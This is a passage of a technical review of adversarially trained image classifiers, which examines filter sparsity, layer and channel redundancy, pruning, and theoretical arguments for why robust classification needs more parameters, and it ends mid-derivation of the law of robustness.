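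As evidence, Gavrikov and Keuper ran one image of a cat, with and without a perturbation, through randomly selected filters of a robust WRN-34-10. In different channels, the perturbation disappeared from different regions, such as the cat, the foreground or the background. This confirms that thresholding happens, but a picture from one network does not show how much of the network's robustness comes from thresholding. Nearly all MNIST pixels are far from the threshold, but photographs have pixels at every brightness, so some are close to any given threshold and remain exposed to perturbations.

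A network trained on images with most of their pixels missing also develops filters that read one pixel, as adversarially trained networks do. In *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, a network trained with several rates of missing pixels had a mixture of these filters and ordinary ones. The robust CIFAR models have a similar mixture, which would make sense if adversarial perturbations with a small budget weaken the relation between neighbouring pixels without destroying it.

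### Does a harder task fill idle capacity?

Gavrikov and Keuper propose that resisting attacks is a harder task, which occupies capacity that would otherwise degenerate into idle or repetitive filters. If so, a harder task should also reduce degenerate filters in networks trained without attacks. Ordinary networks fit this prediction, with the most degenerate filters on CIFAR-10 and the fewest on ImageNet. The cleanest evidence is in *CNN Filter DB*, which compares identical networks trained with identical settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The two datasets have equally many images of the same size, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. The networks trained on CIFAR-10 had more sparse filters, especially in deep layers.

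If the proposal is right, adversarial training should also change little in a network that starts with few idle filters. The ImageNet results fit this prediction, since ordinary ImageNet models already scored close to the best possible values.

The MNIST result is more difficult to explain, because attacks made that task harder too, yet the first layer ended up with more idle filters than after ordinary training. Attacks probably also change which filters are useful. In the first layer, every extra weight gives the attacker direct influence, and one greyscale channel offers few useful single-pixel filters. Deeper layers combine signals that the first layer has already partly cleaned, so additional filters there may do more good than harm. This would explain the exception in the first layer of the CIFAR models, but not the one in their deepest layers.

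The low sparsity could also have a cause unrelated to usefulness. Most training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step unless the gradient of the loss counteracts it. *CNN Filter DB* describes this kind of regularisation as the presumable cause of sparse filters in oversized networks. Once an ordinary network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, the gradient is small and superfluous filters can fade. An adversarially trained network continues to make mistakes on attacked images, so its gradient stays larger and may keep many filters alive that contribute little. Both explanations predict fewer sparse filters, but they differ on whether removing the surviving filters would reduce accuracy. Testing this requires an experiment such as pruning.

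Gavrikov and Keuper stress that varied, non-sparse filters are not enough for robustness, because ordinary ImageNet models have excellent filters by these measures but almost no resistance to attacks. They suspect that such filters are necessary, but the robust MNIST network, whose first layer is mostly idle, is evidence against this.

### Other differences between the two groups of models

The robust models differed from the ordinary ones in more than adversarial training. Some robust models were trained on additional images, but the ordinary CIFAR networks never were, even when their robust counterparts were. Gavrikov and Keuper report that too little training data can produce degenerate filters, so the additional images may account for part of the gap. The robust models also came from some thirty papers, with different training lengths and settings. A fairer comparison would use the same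 data and weight decay for both versions of each architecture, and vary only whether the training was adversarial.

The trend across datasets has a similar problem. The ImageNet models had on average less than a quarter as many 3 × 3 filters as the CIFAR models, although their task was harder. A small network on a hard task has little spare capacity under either kind of training. The robust ImageNet models were also trained against smaller perturbations, of up to 4/255 instead of 8/255. Gavrikov and Keuper acknowledge these differences and leave open whether harder datasets narrow the gap or the CIFAR architectures are just far too large for ordinary training.

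A filter's weights also don't reliably show whether it is useful. In the second layer of the MNIST network, 1,856 of the 2,048 filters read channels that contain no information about the image. These filters are useless whatever their weights, but the sparsity measure would count them as idle only if their weights were near zero. The measure could also count useful filters as idle, because many networks normalise each channel after a convolution, rescaling it to a standard spread, and this can amplify a channel whose filters all have small weights.

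The survey left out the first layers of the ImageNet models because their filters are larger than 3 × 3. Gavrikov and Keuper expected to find the same pattern there, but Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) had already found a different one in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*. They adversarially trained AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 on ImageNet and compared them with ordinary versions. The robust first-layer filters were smoother and less varied, and many edge detectors had lost their colour. In AlexNet, these filters are 11 × 11, so a smooth one averages over many pixels, whereas the CIFAR filters each use only one. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to images, the first-layer channels of the robust AlexNet stayed about as smooth, while those of the ordinary AlexNet became rougher.

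Chen and colleagues measured smoothness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights. Its average over the convolutional layers fell from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet, but rose slightly in ResNet-50, from 18.4 to 20.0. The smoothing is less general than their summary suggests. They trained against ℓ2 attacks, which did not produce threshold filters on MNIST either. The norm, the filter size or the images could each explain the contrast with CIFAR.

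*What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) reports that adversarially trained ImageNet models have smaller values in their first layers, and interprets this as making the models insensitive to weak edges and textures. Smaller values do not imply more idle filters, since scaling all values down by the same factor leaves a layer's sparsity unchanged.

### Filter sensitivity across training budgets

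The survey compared networks with and without adversarial training. In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) varied the perturbation budget used in training. On CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 at budgets from 0 to 12/255 in steps of 1/255, and a WRN-28-10 in steps of 2/255. They measured each filter's sensitivity by its largest absolute weight and averaged this over each layer. At every budget, the first two layers had much higher averages than the rest. In the ResNet-18, the most sensitive filter in each of these two layers also became more sensitive as the budget grew. They conclude that the first two layers are mainly responsible for passing perturbations on.

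Their measure does not support such a strong conclusion. As with the MNIST filters, an attacker's influence on a filter depends on the sum of its absolute weights, not on the largest one. A filter with one weight of 1 and a filter with nine weights of 1 have the same largest weight, but the attacker can change the second filter's output nine times as much. Adversarial training concentrates first-layer weights on the centre pixel, which can raise the largest weight while lowering the true sensitivity. The first two layers of the WRN-28-10 also have only 3 and 16 input channels, while most later layers have at least 160. Layers with more inputs usually start with smaller weights, so some of the gap probably existed before training.

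Sridhar and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence. They rounded the numbers in the feature maps after one chosen layer, which erases small changes much as a threshold does. For a ResNet-18 trained and attacked at 8/255, rounding after the first layer raised accuracy from 48.8% to 51.0%, more than rounding after any later layer. But the first layer's apparent importance was largely due to the attack, which had been computed on the network without rounding. When they used an attack that took the rounding into account, accuracy with rounding after the first layer was 48.7%, no better than without rounding, while rounding after later layers did slightly better, at 49.3% to 49.6%.

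### Designing a robust first layer by hand

Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2025), in *First Line of Defense*, tried to get robustness from the first layer alone, without adversarial training. Their design uses many large filters, unlike the MNIST network with its few small ones. In the first layer of ResNet-20, a small residual network, they increased the output channels from 16 to 256 and the filter size from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15, which raises the layer's weights from 432 to 172,800. After the convolution, a pooling step replaces each value with the largest in the surrounding 5 × 5 square. The large filters are meant to average out the attacker's noise, and the pooling is meant to suppress more of it.

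On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1/255, the layer raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.4% to 55.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 83.1%. Suresh and colleagues also tried every combination of the three changes, which shows when additional filters help. These are the accuracies under a 40-step PGD attack:

| First layer | 16 output channels | 256 output channels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 filters, no pooling | 27.2% | 29.9% |
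| 3 × 3 filters, pooling | 45.4% | 49.9% |
| 15 × 15 filters, no pooling | 45.5% | 40.1% |
| 15 × 15 filters, pooling | 51.7% | 59.9% |

Adding channels alone gained less than three points, and adding them with large filters but no pooling made the network less robust. Extra channels helped most when combined with both large filters and pooling, so the benefit of extra first-layer capacity depends on the other changes. These networks learned from unaltered images, so the results do not show whether adversarial training would keep all 256 channels in use.

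The robustness is also limited to very small budgets. An earlier version of the paper with a supplement, *First line of defense* (2024), reports AutoAttack accuracies of 55.2% at 1/255, 27.1% at 2/255, 3.0% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255, the standard budget for CIFAR-10. Suresh and colleagues call the design competitive with adversarial training, but on CIFAR-10 they compare it with a ResNet-20 that was trained on one-step attacks at 8/255 and scored 36.5% when tested at 1/255. Training at the same budget as the test works far better. The ResNet-18 that Sridhar and colleagues trained at 1/255 scored 84.6% under PGD at that budget, although it is a much larger network and PGD is a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

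On ImageNet the layer gave no useful robustness by itself, so Suresh and colleagues combined it with adversarial training. The resulting ResNet-50 scored 53.0% under AutoAttack, against 1.1% for a baseline without the layer. The 2025 version describes that baseline as adversarially trained, but the 2024 version does not. If the 2024 description is correct, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the layer from that of adversarial training.

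Neither version reports an attack adapted to the new layer. Suresh and colleagues used a one-step attack, PGD and AutoAttack with its default settings, and their results suggest that PGD was not working well. Its forty steps should lower accuracy at least as much as a single step, but at 1/255 the modified ResNet-20 scored 60.0% under PGD and 59.6% under the one-step attack. The same reversal occurred with three other architectures. Severe gradient masking is unlikely, because AutoAttack includes a search that uses no gradients and accuracy falls to zero at larger budgets. But the pooling step passes gradients back only through the largest value in each square, and an attacker could compute gradients through a smoother approximation instead. Until someone tries this, the 55% at 1/255 is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

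## Are the layers and channels of a robust network redundant?

A robust network has a good deal of redundant capacity once it is trained. Researchers have pruned large robust networks and kept much of their robustness, whereas small networks trained adversarially from the start did worse. Training therefore seems to need more capacity than the finished network does. Other researchers have compared the outputs of a network's layers and channels without pruning it. Their results are harder to interpret, and some conflict.

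All of these methods go beyond counting idle filters, since a filter with large weights can still be dispensable.

### Comparing layers with CKA

To compare two layers, one runs the same images through the network and records what each layer outputs. The layers may have different numbers of neurons, so one cannot simply subtract one set of outputs from the other. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares how the layers arrange the images, and is high if images that are close together in one layer are also close together in the other. Let X hold the outputs of the first layer, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron, and let Y hold those of the second. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version of CKA is

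$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^{2}}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where ‖·‖F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the first layer is a single neuron whose centred outputs for four images are 1, 1, −1 and −1. A second neuron with outputs 2, 2, −2 and −2 separates the images in the same way, so its CKA with the first is 1. A third neuron with outputs 1, −1, 1 and −1 separates them differently and has a CKA of 0 with the first. A layer containing both the first and third neurons has a CKA of 0.71 with the first neuron alone.

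If several consecutive layers have CKA scores close to 1 with one another, none of them rearranges the images much, which suggests that the network has more layers than it needs. But CKA mostly reflects the patterns with the largest outputs, so two layers can score close to 1 and still differ in something important. If the added neuron in the example had outputs a tenth as large, the score would be 0.99995, yet the next layer could multiply those outputs by ten and use them to classify the images.

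### Similar layers in robust networks

Cianfarani, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, used CKA to compare ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They studied wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on two small ImageNet subsets. The layers of the ordinary networks formed blocks, with high similarity within a block and low similarity to layers outside it. Earlier research had found that such blocks emerge as ordinary networks become wider, so the blocks look like a sign of spare capacity.

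In the robust networks the blocks were much fainter, and layers far apart resembled one another. The blocks faded further as the training budget grew, and eventually disappeared. Cianfarani and colleagues conclude that the layers of robust networks are less redundant, despite this widespread similarity. They argue that raising the budget has the same effect as shrinking the network, because narrower networks also had slightly fainter blocks and a larger budget makes the task harder, which leaves the same network with less capacity relative to the task.

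Their results on width make it doubtful that a shortage of capacity explains the faint blocks. If it did, a much larger network should have brought the blocks back, but increasing capacity by an order of magnitude changed the pattern very little. At large budgets, width made almost no difference. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training favours small corrections. Each block of a residual network adds a correction to its input, and large corrections can amplify a perturbation. Keeping the corrections small would make all the layers similar whether or not capacity was short. Cianfarani and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only correlations.

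They also compared each layer of a WRN-28-10 after every epoch (one pass through the training images) with its final state after 100 epochs. The first two stages were close to their final state after ten epochs, but the later layers kept changing, sometimes abruptly from one epoch to the next. After about 30 epochs, the loss on attacked validation images began to rise while the training loss continued to fall. From then on, the later layers changed a great deal while the early ones stayed almost the same.

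Cianfarani and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers overfit. The trained network classified 98.2% of attacked training images correctly but only 44.2% of attacked test images. Its deeper layers evidently kept using their capacity to learn details of the training set that did not help with new images. Layers can thus use capacity without adding robustness, which would be a reason to give the last stage fewer channels before training.

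### Channels with nearly the same output

Channels can duplicate one another just as layers can. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, counted near-duplicate channels in networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For a given image, they treated each feature map as a vector and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of active maps. They grouped maps whose similarity exceeded 0.95 and took the number of groups as the effective number of channels.

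Robust networks had more near-duplicates than ordinary ones, and the number grew with the level of robustness. The effect was strongest in the largest networks. This is compatible with Gavrikov and Keuper's finding that the filters of robust networks are more varied, because filters with very different weights can produce almost the same output. For example, if one filter reads the left pixel of a pair and another reads the right, their weight vectors are orthogonal, but their feature maps are nearly identical on a smooth image.

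Carletti and colleagues also counted the feature maps in which at least 95% of the values were positive for every image in the dataset. Robust networks had more of these too. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so it does almost nothing in these channels, and the network loses some of its ability to represent complicated functions. These channels are quite unlike the digit network's threshold filters, which output zero for much of the image.

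The two findings are probably connected, because cosine similarity, unlike CKA, does not subtract the mean. If two feature maps each have a mean of 10 and vary around it independently with a standard deviation of 1, their cosine similarity is about 100/101, or 0.99, so they count as duplicates. Robust networks could therefore have more apparent duplicates because more of their channels are always positive. Subtracting each map's mean before comparing would show how many duplicates remain.

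Carletti and colleagues suggest that robust networks may benefit from redundancy, much as engineers add redundant signals to protect messages from noise. Redundancy helps against random noise because the noise affects each copy differently, but exact copies would not help against an attack, since a perturbation that shifts one copy shifts them all.

Carletti and colleagues also retrained only the final linear layer of a robust network, using unaltered images. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 3, clean accuracy rose from 59.3% to 67.7%, while robust accuracy fell from 22.9% to 8.7%. The network had been computing useful features that its original final layer did not use. They take this as a sign that the network does not fully exploit its capacity. But using these features made the network much easier to attack, which is a good reason to leave them out. At a budget of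 0.5, the standard one for ℓ2 attacks, retraining raised clean accuracy by only 0.4 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.1.

### What individual channels respond to

A robust network may need more channels than an ordinary one, even if none are duplicates, because each channel may do less. Chen and colleagues make this argument for their ImageNet networks, where smoother first-layer filters were the first sign of simpler processing. They examined the deeper layers with Network Dissection, which compares where a channel is active in images with where people have outlined about 1,400 concepts, such as dogs, stripes and the colour red. For each concept, it divides the area where the channel is active and the concept is present by the total area where the channel is active, the concept is present, or both. The concept with the highest ratio becomes the channel's label.

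After adversarial training, more channels detected colours and textures, and fewer detected objects and parts of objects. In GoogLeNet, the number of colour detectors rose by 102% and texture detectors by 34%, while the number of object detectors fell by 20% and part detectors by 26%. The detected objects were also simpler. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer dog detectors and 13 fewer cat detectors than the ordinary one, but 40 more sky detectors and 12 more ceiling detectors.

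The robust network's channels were also more selective. Chen and colleagues counted the concepts for which a channel's ratio was at least 0.01, and found an average of 22.43 per channel in the robust network, compared with 26.07 in the ordinary one. They infer that a robust network needs more neurons to do everything a complex ordinary network does, which would fit reports that adversarial training needs larger networks.

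The effect is too small to support much of this. If the number of concepts per channel were all that mattered, 16% more channels would make up the difference. That is about 35% more weights, since the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width. By comparison, Ye and colleagues started with a digit network four times as wide as the one that had failed to train. The average also doesn't account for overlap between channels. A hundred channels that all detect sky cover less than a hundred that detect different things, even if each channel responds to the same number of concepts.

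The labels are also incomplete. Chen and colleagues set channels to zero one at a time and tested the networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Removing a channel labelled as a texture detector could also stop the network from recognising shapes, so a channel may have functions that its label does not cover. Simpler channels can also arise without adversarial training. A ResNet-50 trained on images with their original textures replaced also had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object detectors. The simplicity findings are therefore compatible with robust networks needing more channels, but they do not show that robustness causes this need.

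### Which paths are active

We can also see how a network divides its capacity by looking at which parts it uses for which images. In a ReLU network, a signal passes through a neuron only if the neuron's input is positive, so each image opens some paths from input to output and closes others. Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025), in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, studied these paths in a network designed to make them easy to inspect. One half of the network processes the image with linear layers and determines which gates open. The other half receives a constant input instead of the image and multiplies its signals by those gates.

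They trained small fully connected networks of this type to tell two digits apart and measured how much the active paths for different images overlapped. The table gives the base-2 logarithm of the total overlap between images of different digits, so an increase of 1 means twice as much overlap. The last two columns compare attacked images of one digit with unaltered images of the other.

| Digits | Unaltered, ordinary network | Unaltered, robust network | Attacked, ordinary network | Attacked, robust network |
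|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 | 24.6 | 24.8 | 26.9 | 24.8 |
| 1 and 7 | 20.0 | 22.8 | 25.8 | 23.9 |
| 0 and 6 | 21.2 | 22.9 | 26.5 | 24.0 |
| 1 and 5 | 20.4 | 22.9 | 27.2 | 24.1 |
| 3 and 9 | 23.7 | 24.4 | 27.0 | 24.4 |
| 2 and 9 | 23.3 | 24.0 | 27.0 | 24.2 |

For the digits 1 and 7, an attack multiplied the overlap by about 56 in the ordinary network but only by about 2 in the robust one. Adversarial training thus made it much harder for an attacker to open the paths that belong to the other digit. On unaltered images, however, Rao and colleagues' figures show more overlap in the robust network for all six pairs, although they describe the robust networks as using non-overlapping paths for different classes. Their convolutional networks showed both patterns. For the digits 0 and 1, the share of active gates that the two digits had in common rose under attack from 59.7% to 78.1% in the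 ordinary network, and from 66.2% to 70.2% in the robust one.

Images of the same digit shared fewer paths in the robust networks for five of the six pairs, but slightly more for 1 and 7. Rao and colleagues take this to mean that the robust networks use their capacity better, by spreading similar images over more of their paths. However, they report total overlap without dividing by the number of open paths. The total would also fall if a robust network opened fewer paths for each image, and it would then be using less of its capacity. A fully connected network trained on all ten digits was also a poor classifier, with only 66.4% clean accuracy after adversarial training, although the convolutional version reached 97.5%.

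### Disturbing one layer at a time

Comparing outputs cannot show whether a network needs a layer, but changing the layer can. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, searched for the most harmful small change to each layer of a robust network. If θᵢ stands for a layer's weights and R for the loss on attacked images, they estimated

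$$\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert_2\,\le\,0.1\,\lVert\theta_i\rVert_2}\ R(\theta_i+\Delta)-R(\theta_i).$$

The change Δ can have at most a tenth of the Euclidean length of the layer's weights, and the other layers stay fixed. The attacked images were generated only once, on the original network, to save computation.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the worst change to one layer in the second of the four stages lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points. The worst change to a layer in the last stage lowered it by 53.03 points, nearly all the robust accuracy the network had. Zhu and colleagues call the second-stage layer redundant and conclude that adversarial training does not fully use a network's capacity.

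The test changes a layer's weights by at most a tenth of their norm, which is small compared with removing the layer. Setting weights to zero stays within this limit only if their squares add up to at most 1% of the total for the layer. The test therefore suggests that one could prune the smallest weights of the insensitive layer, but not that the network could do without the layer. An attacker could also compute new perturbations for the changed network.

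Zhu and colleagues then tried to put the apparently spare capacity to use. They retrained the least sensitive layers on unaltered images, and blended the new weights with the old ones to preserve robustness. These are the accuracies for the ResNet-18, with robust accuracy measured by ten-step PGD:

| Layers retrained | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46% | 53.63% |
| Least sensitive layer | 83.44% | 53.65% |
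| Two least sensitive | 83.41% | 52.47% |
| Five least sensitive | 83.70% | 52.35% |
| All | 83.56% | 52.66% |

Retraining one layer raised clean accuracy by two points without reducing robustness. Retraining a second layer as well brought no further gain and lowered robust accuracy by over a point. Two layers that each seem redundant on their own may therefore depend on each other, so one cannot add up the spare capacity found in each layer. For a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, retraining one layer raised clean accuracy by only half a point.

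A more drastic test replaces a layer's trained weights with fresh initial ones. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, did this in ResNet-50 and found that the early layers of the adversarially trained network were especially sensitive to it, unlike those of the ordinary network. They also retrained parts of several networks, with and without attacks. On CIFAR-10, a network was robust only if its early layers had learned from attacked images. So a robust network depends heavily on its early layers, even though adversarial training can leave some of their filters idle.

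Zhu and colleagues found the most sensitive layer in the last stage, but they made small changes to the weights that were designed to do as much harm as possible. Such changes could be most effective there because the last stage's layers have the most weights to alter. Neither experiment tests whether a layer would work with fewer weights.

### How pruning works

Pruning tests for this redundancy, usually starting with a large network that has already been adversarially trained. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) explains that a pruning algorithm chooses a mask m, which has a 1 for every weight to keep and a 0 for every weight to remove. The share of weights removed is the sparsity, κ. Adversarial training then continues on the remaining weights, giving a network with weights m ⊙ θ′, where θ′ stands for the retrained weights and ⊙ multiplies entry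 by entry.

The simplest pruning methods remove the same fraction of weights from every layer, choosing those with the smallest absolute values. At 50% sparsity, the weights 0.50, −0.02, 0.30 and 0.01 would have the mask 1, 0, 1, 0, where 0 marks a removed weight. But a small weight can matter if later layers amplify its effect. *HYDRA* (2020) therefore introduced a method that learns an importance score for each weight by minimising the loss on attacked images, and removes the weights with the lowest scores. A later method, HARP, also learns how many weights to remove from each layer.

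A WRN-28-10 pruned to 99% sparsity keeps about 365,000 of its 36.5 million parameters. That is fewer than the 0.6 million in Zagoruyko and Komodakis's narrowest 40-layer network, but the pruned network may still have all its channels. Pruning individual weights eliminates a channel only if every weight feeding that channel is removed. Pruning whole filters leaves an ordinary network with fewer channels, so it better tests whether the channels are redundant.

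### Pruning a large network or training a small one

Ye and colleagues compared pruned networks with small ones trained from scratch. A digit classifier pruned to six filters was robust, but one trained from scratch at that size almost never learned anything. They also pruned VGG-16, an older 16-layer design, and ResNet-18, removing individual weights, columns of weights or whole filters while adversarial training continued. According to the summary in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (2021), robustness fell as they removed more of the network, but a pruned large network was still more robust than an unpruned network with a similar number of parameters.

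A large network starts with more random weights, some of which may happen to be useful, but this does not fully explain its advantage. In ordinary training, the "lottery ticket hypothesis" holds that a large network contains a small one that would learn well by itself if it kept its original starting weights. When Ye and colleagues tested this by giving the small network the starting weights it had inherited from the large one, it still could not combine robustness with high clean accuracy. The other weights therefore probably do something useful during training before they become dispensable.

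The comparison is clearest for the digit network, because the pruned and small versions ended with the same layers and filters. When pruning removes scattered weights, the pruned network is wide and sparse, while a small network with a similar parameter count is narrow and dense. Part of the pruned network's advantage could come from its greater width. Pruned networks may also receive more training in total, but that seems unlikely to explain the digit result, where most of the small networks made no progress.

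A robust network may not need every channel at the start of training. In *GRAPE*, a network that gained its channels gradually outperformed one that had them all from the start, though gradual growth may not explain the whole gain. The experiment suggests that the timing of extra capacity matters, but it does not show that a small network can be trained to the end without that capacity, because the grown network ended at full size.

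Which weights can be removed depends on what the network has to do. Zöllner reports that compression can preserve both clean and robust accuracy if the method takes attacks into account, but may reduce robustness if it does not. A weight that contributes little on unaltered images may therefore be important under attack. Zöllner also describes work in which sparse weights improved robustness under adversarial training. This could happen at moderate sparsity because every weight in a filter gives the attacker some influence over the filter's output.

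How small a robust network can be is still unclear. According to *Two is Better than One* (2025), which proposes a rival method, earlier pruning methods lost robustness at high sparsity and struggled against attacks adapted to them. But some of that failure may come from removing the wrong weights. *S2AP* (2025) changed how existing methods search for importance scores, favouring scores for which small changes do little harm. On CIFAR-10, this improved robust accuracy for every method and sparsity level tested. The networks had the same number of weights as before, so the earlier results understated how robust a network of that size can be.

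## Why might robust classification need more parameters than ordinary classification?

An ordinary classifier has to put each image on the correct side of its decision boundary, while a robust one must also put every permitted alteration of the image on that side. This can require a much more complicated boundary. Theorists have proved that, for some data, robust classification needs a far larger network, but their proofs rest on assumptions that photographs may not meet. For other data, including images of digits that are almost black and white, a simple rule is enough for robustness.

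### Separating boxes instead of points

Mądry and colleagues give a geometric argument for larger networks. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the permitted alterations of an image fill a box that extends ε to either side along each axis. A straight line can separate two classes of points and still cut through the boxes around them. Take four points in a plane, with ε = 0.3:

| Point | Class | Horizontal extent of box | Vertical extent of box |
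|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | A | 0.7 to 1.3 | −0.2 to 0.4 |
| (2, −0.1) | B | 1.7 to 2.3 | −0.4 to 0.2 |
| (3, 0.1) | A | 2.7 to 3.3 | −0.2 to 0.4 |
| (4, −0.1) | B | 3.7 to 4.3 | −0.4 to 0.2 |

The horizontal axis separates the classes but cuts all four boxes. Every other straight line that separates the classes also cuts at least one box. The box around (2, −0.1) contains (2, 0.1), the midpoint of the two A points. Any line with both A points on one side has this midpoint on that side too, so a line that puts (2, −0.1) on the other side must cut its box.

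A robust classifier does exist, because the boxes do not overlap. It can ignore the height and use the sign of a function of the horizontal position x:

$$f(x)=3-2x+4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-3).$$

This function equals 1, −1, 1 and −1 at the four points and changes sign halfway between neighbours. The ordinary rule needs no ReLU, while the robust one needs two. If the row continues in the same pattern, the straight line still separates the unaltered points, but a robust network with one hidden layer needs another ReLU for every further point, because each ReLU adds at most one bend.

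The line would also be robust if the budget were below 0.1. The extra complexity is needed only when the budget is large enough for the attacker to cross the simple boundary. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) reports a similar pattern for ReLU networks that must fit any N training points whose classes lie a minimum distance apart. Fitting the points takes roughly √N parameters. Fitting them robustly takes about the same number if the perturbations are small relative to that distance, and more as the perturbations grow.

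### Data with simple and complex robust rules

How much more complex a classifier must be to be robust depends on the data. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed two tasks for which the added complexity differs greatly.

The first task is close to the black-and-white data model of Schmidt and colleagues. Each image has a label of +1 or −1, and each pixel, also +1 or −1, matches the label with probability 0.51. With 10,000 pixels, the sum of the pixels leans towards the correct label by 200 on average, with a standard deviation of about 100, so its sign is right about 98% of the time. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can move the sum by 5,000 and defeat this rule on almost every image. A rule that reads a single pixel resists the attack but is right only 51% of the time. Nakkiran proved that every linear rule fails on a substantial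 share of attacked images, but rounding each pixel to +1 or −1 first removes the attack. The threshold filters in the robust digit network approximate this rounding with very few weights, so a robust rule for such images can be simple.

Nakkiran's second task has no such shortcut. Each input consists of a bit string z and one extra number, ε·g(z), where the function g labels each string 0 or 1. An ordinary classifier can read the label off the extra number. An attacker with budget ε can erase that number, so a robust classifier has to compute g(z) from the bits. If g labeled 20-bit strings at random, the classifier would in effect need a table of 1,048,576 entries, and each additional bit would double its size. Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature. The task proves that robustness can require exponentially more complexity, but it gives no estimate for real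 images.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, reached a similar result for data that a flat boundary separates. They extended the zigzag row of points to d dimensions by placing points on a grid and moving each one slightly above or below a plane. The plane classifies the unaltered points perfectly, but a small perturbation can move a point across the plane, so a robust classifier must encode the label at each grid position. With five positions along each of its d − 1 axes, the grid has 5 points in two dimensions and 1,953,125 in ten.

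Li and colleagues turned the number of points into a number of parameters using the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For ReLU networks, the VC dimension grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters, so networks that can fit every labelling of an exponentially large grid need exponentially many parameters. This remains true even if the networks may fail on a small constant share of the points.

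Fitting a training set robustly takes far fewer parameters than the exponential number required for robust accuracy on new data. Li and colleagues proved that roughly Nd parameters are enough to fit N well-separated training examples in d dimensions, and that at least on the order of √(Nd) are necessary. For a dataset the size of MNIST, with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, these bounds are about 47 million and 7,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

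The grid result concerns the hardest labelling, and real labels are presumably much more regular. The result is also as much about data as about parameters, because a training set gives labels only for the grid positions it contains. Even an exponentially large network could not learn the other labels from a small sample. Li and colleagues find that a smaller network is enough when the data lie on a surface with k dimensions, since the required size then grows exponentially with k instead of d. They cite an estimate that k is about ten for MNIST.

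Some evidence from trained networks suggests that more complex functions resist attack better. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) varied how strongly networks favoured simple functions. Robustness to four gradient-based attacks tended to improve with complexity, but simpler functions sometimes did better against an attack that used only the network's output scores. Gradient masking could also produce this pattern, so the result is weak support for the geometric argument.

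### The law of robustness

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a more general relation between a model's size and its smoothness. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in a function's output per unit of Euclidean distance between inputs. If the sign of the output gives the class and the output for an image is 1, a perturbation shorter than 1/L cannot change the class. A small L therefore guarantees some robustness.

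Their theorem concerns n training examples with d-dimensional inputs and labels between −1 and 1. It considers all the functions that a model with p parameters can represent. With high probability, every such function f satisfies

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2\le\sigma^2-\eta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ \tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right).$$

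Here σ² is the noise level, the average variance of the label given the input. A function whose training error is below σ² by a margin η must be fitting some of the noise. Ω̃ omits constants and logarithmic factors. With about n parameters, the bound is of order √d, and with nd parameters it falls to order 1. Fitting noisy data smoothly therefore takes about d times as many parameters as just fitting it.

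The theorem needs the noise level to be positive. Without noise, the correct rule might itself be smooth and need few parameters. Small changes in the parameters must also cause only small changes in the function, and the parameters must not be astronomically large, since a single unlimited number could encode a whole library of functions. Finally, the inputs must come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that a smooth function of the input is almost always close to its average:

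$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big).$$

With d = 784 and c = 1, a function with L = 1 differs from its average by 0.5 or more with probability below 10⁻⁴². With L = 28, the bound exceeds 1, so it does not limit how much the function varies. Suitably scaled Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres satisfy this bound.

The proof starts with one fixed function and random labels of +1 and −1. To fit them, the function must be near +1 on about half the inputs and near −1 on the others. Its average cannot be close to both values, so the function must be far from its average on about half the inputs. By isoperimetry, the chance that it is far from its average on any one input is at most about exp(−d/L²). The inputs are independent, so the chance of fitting all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.

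A model offers many functions to choose from. Among N functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most N times as large:

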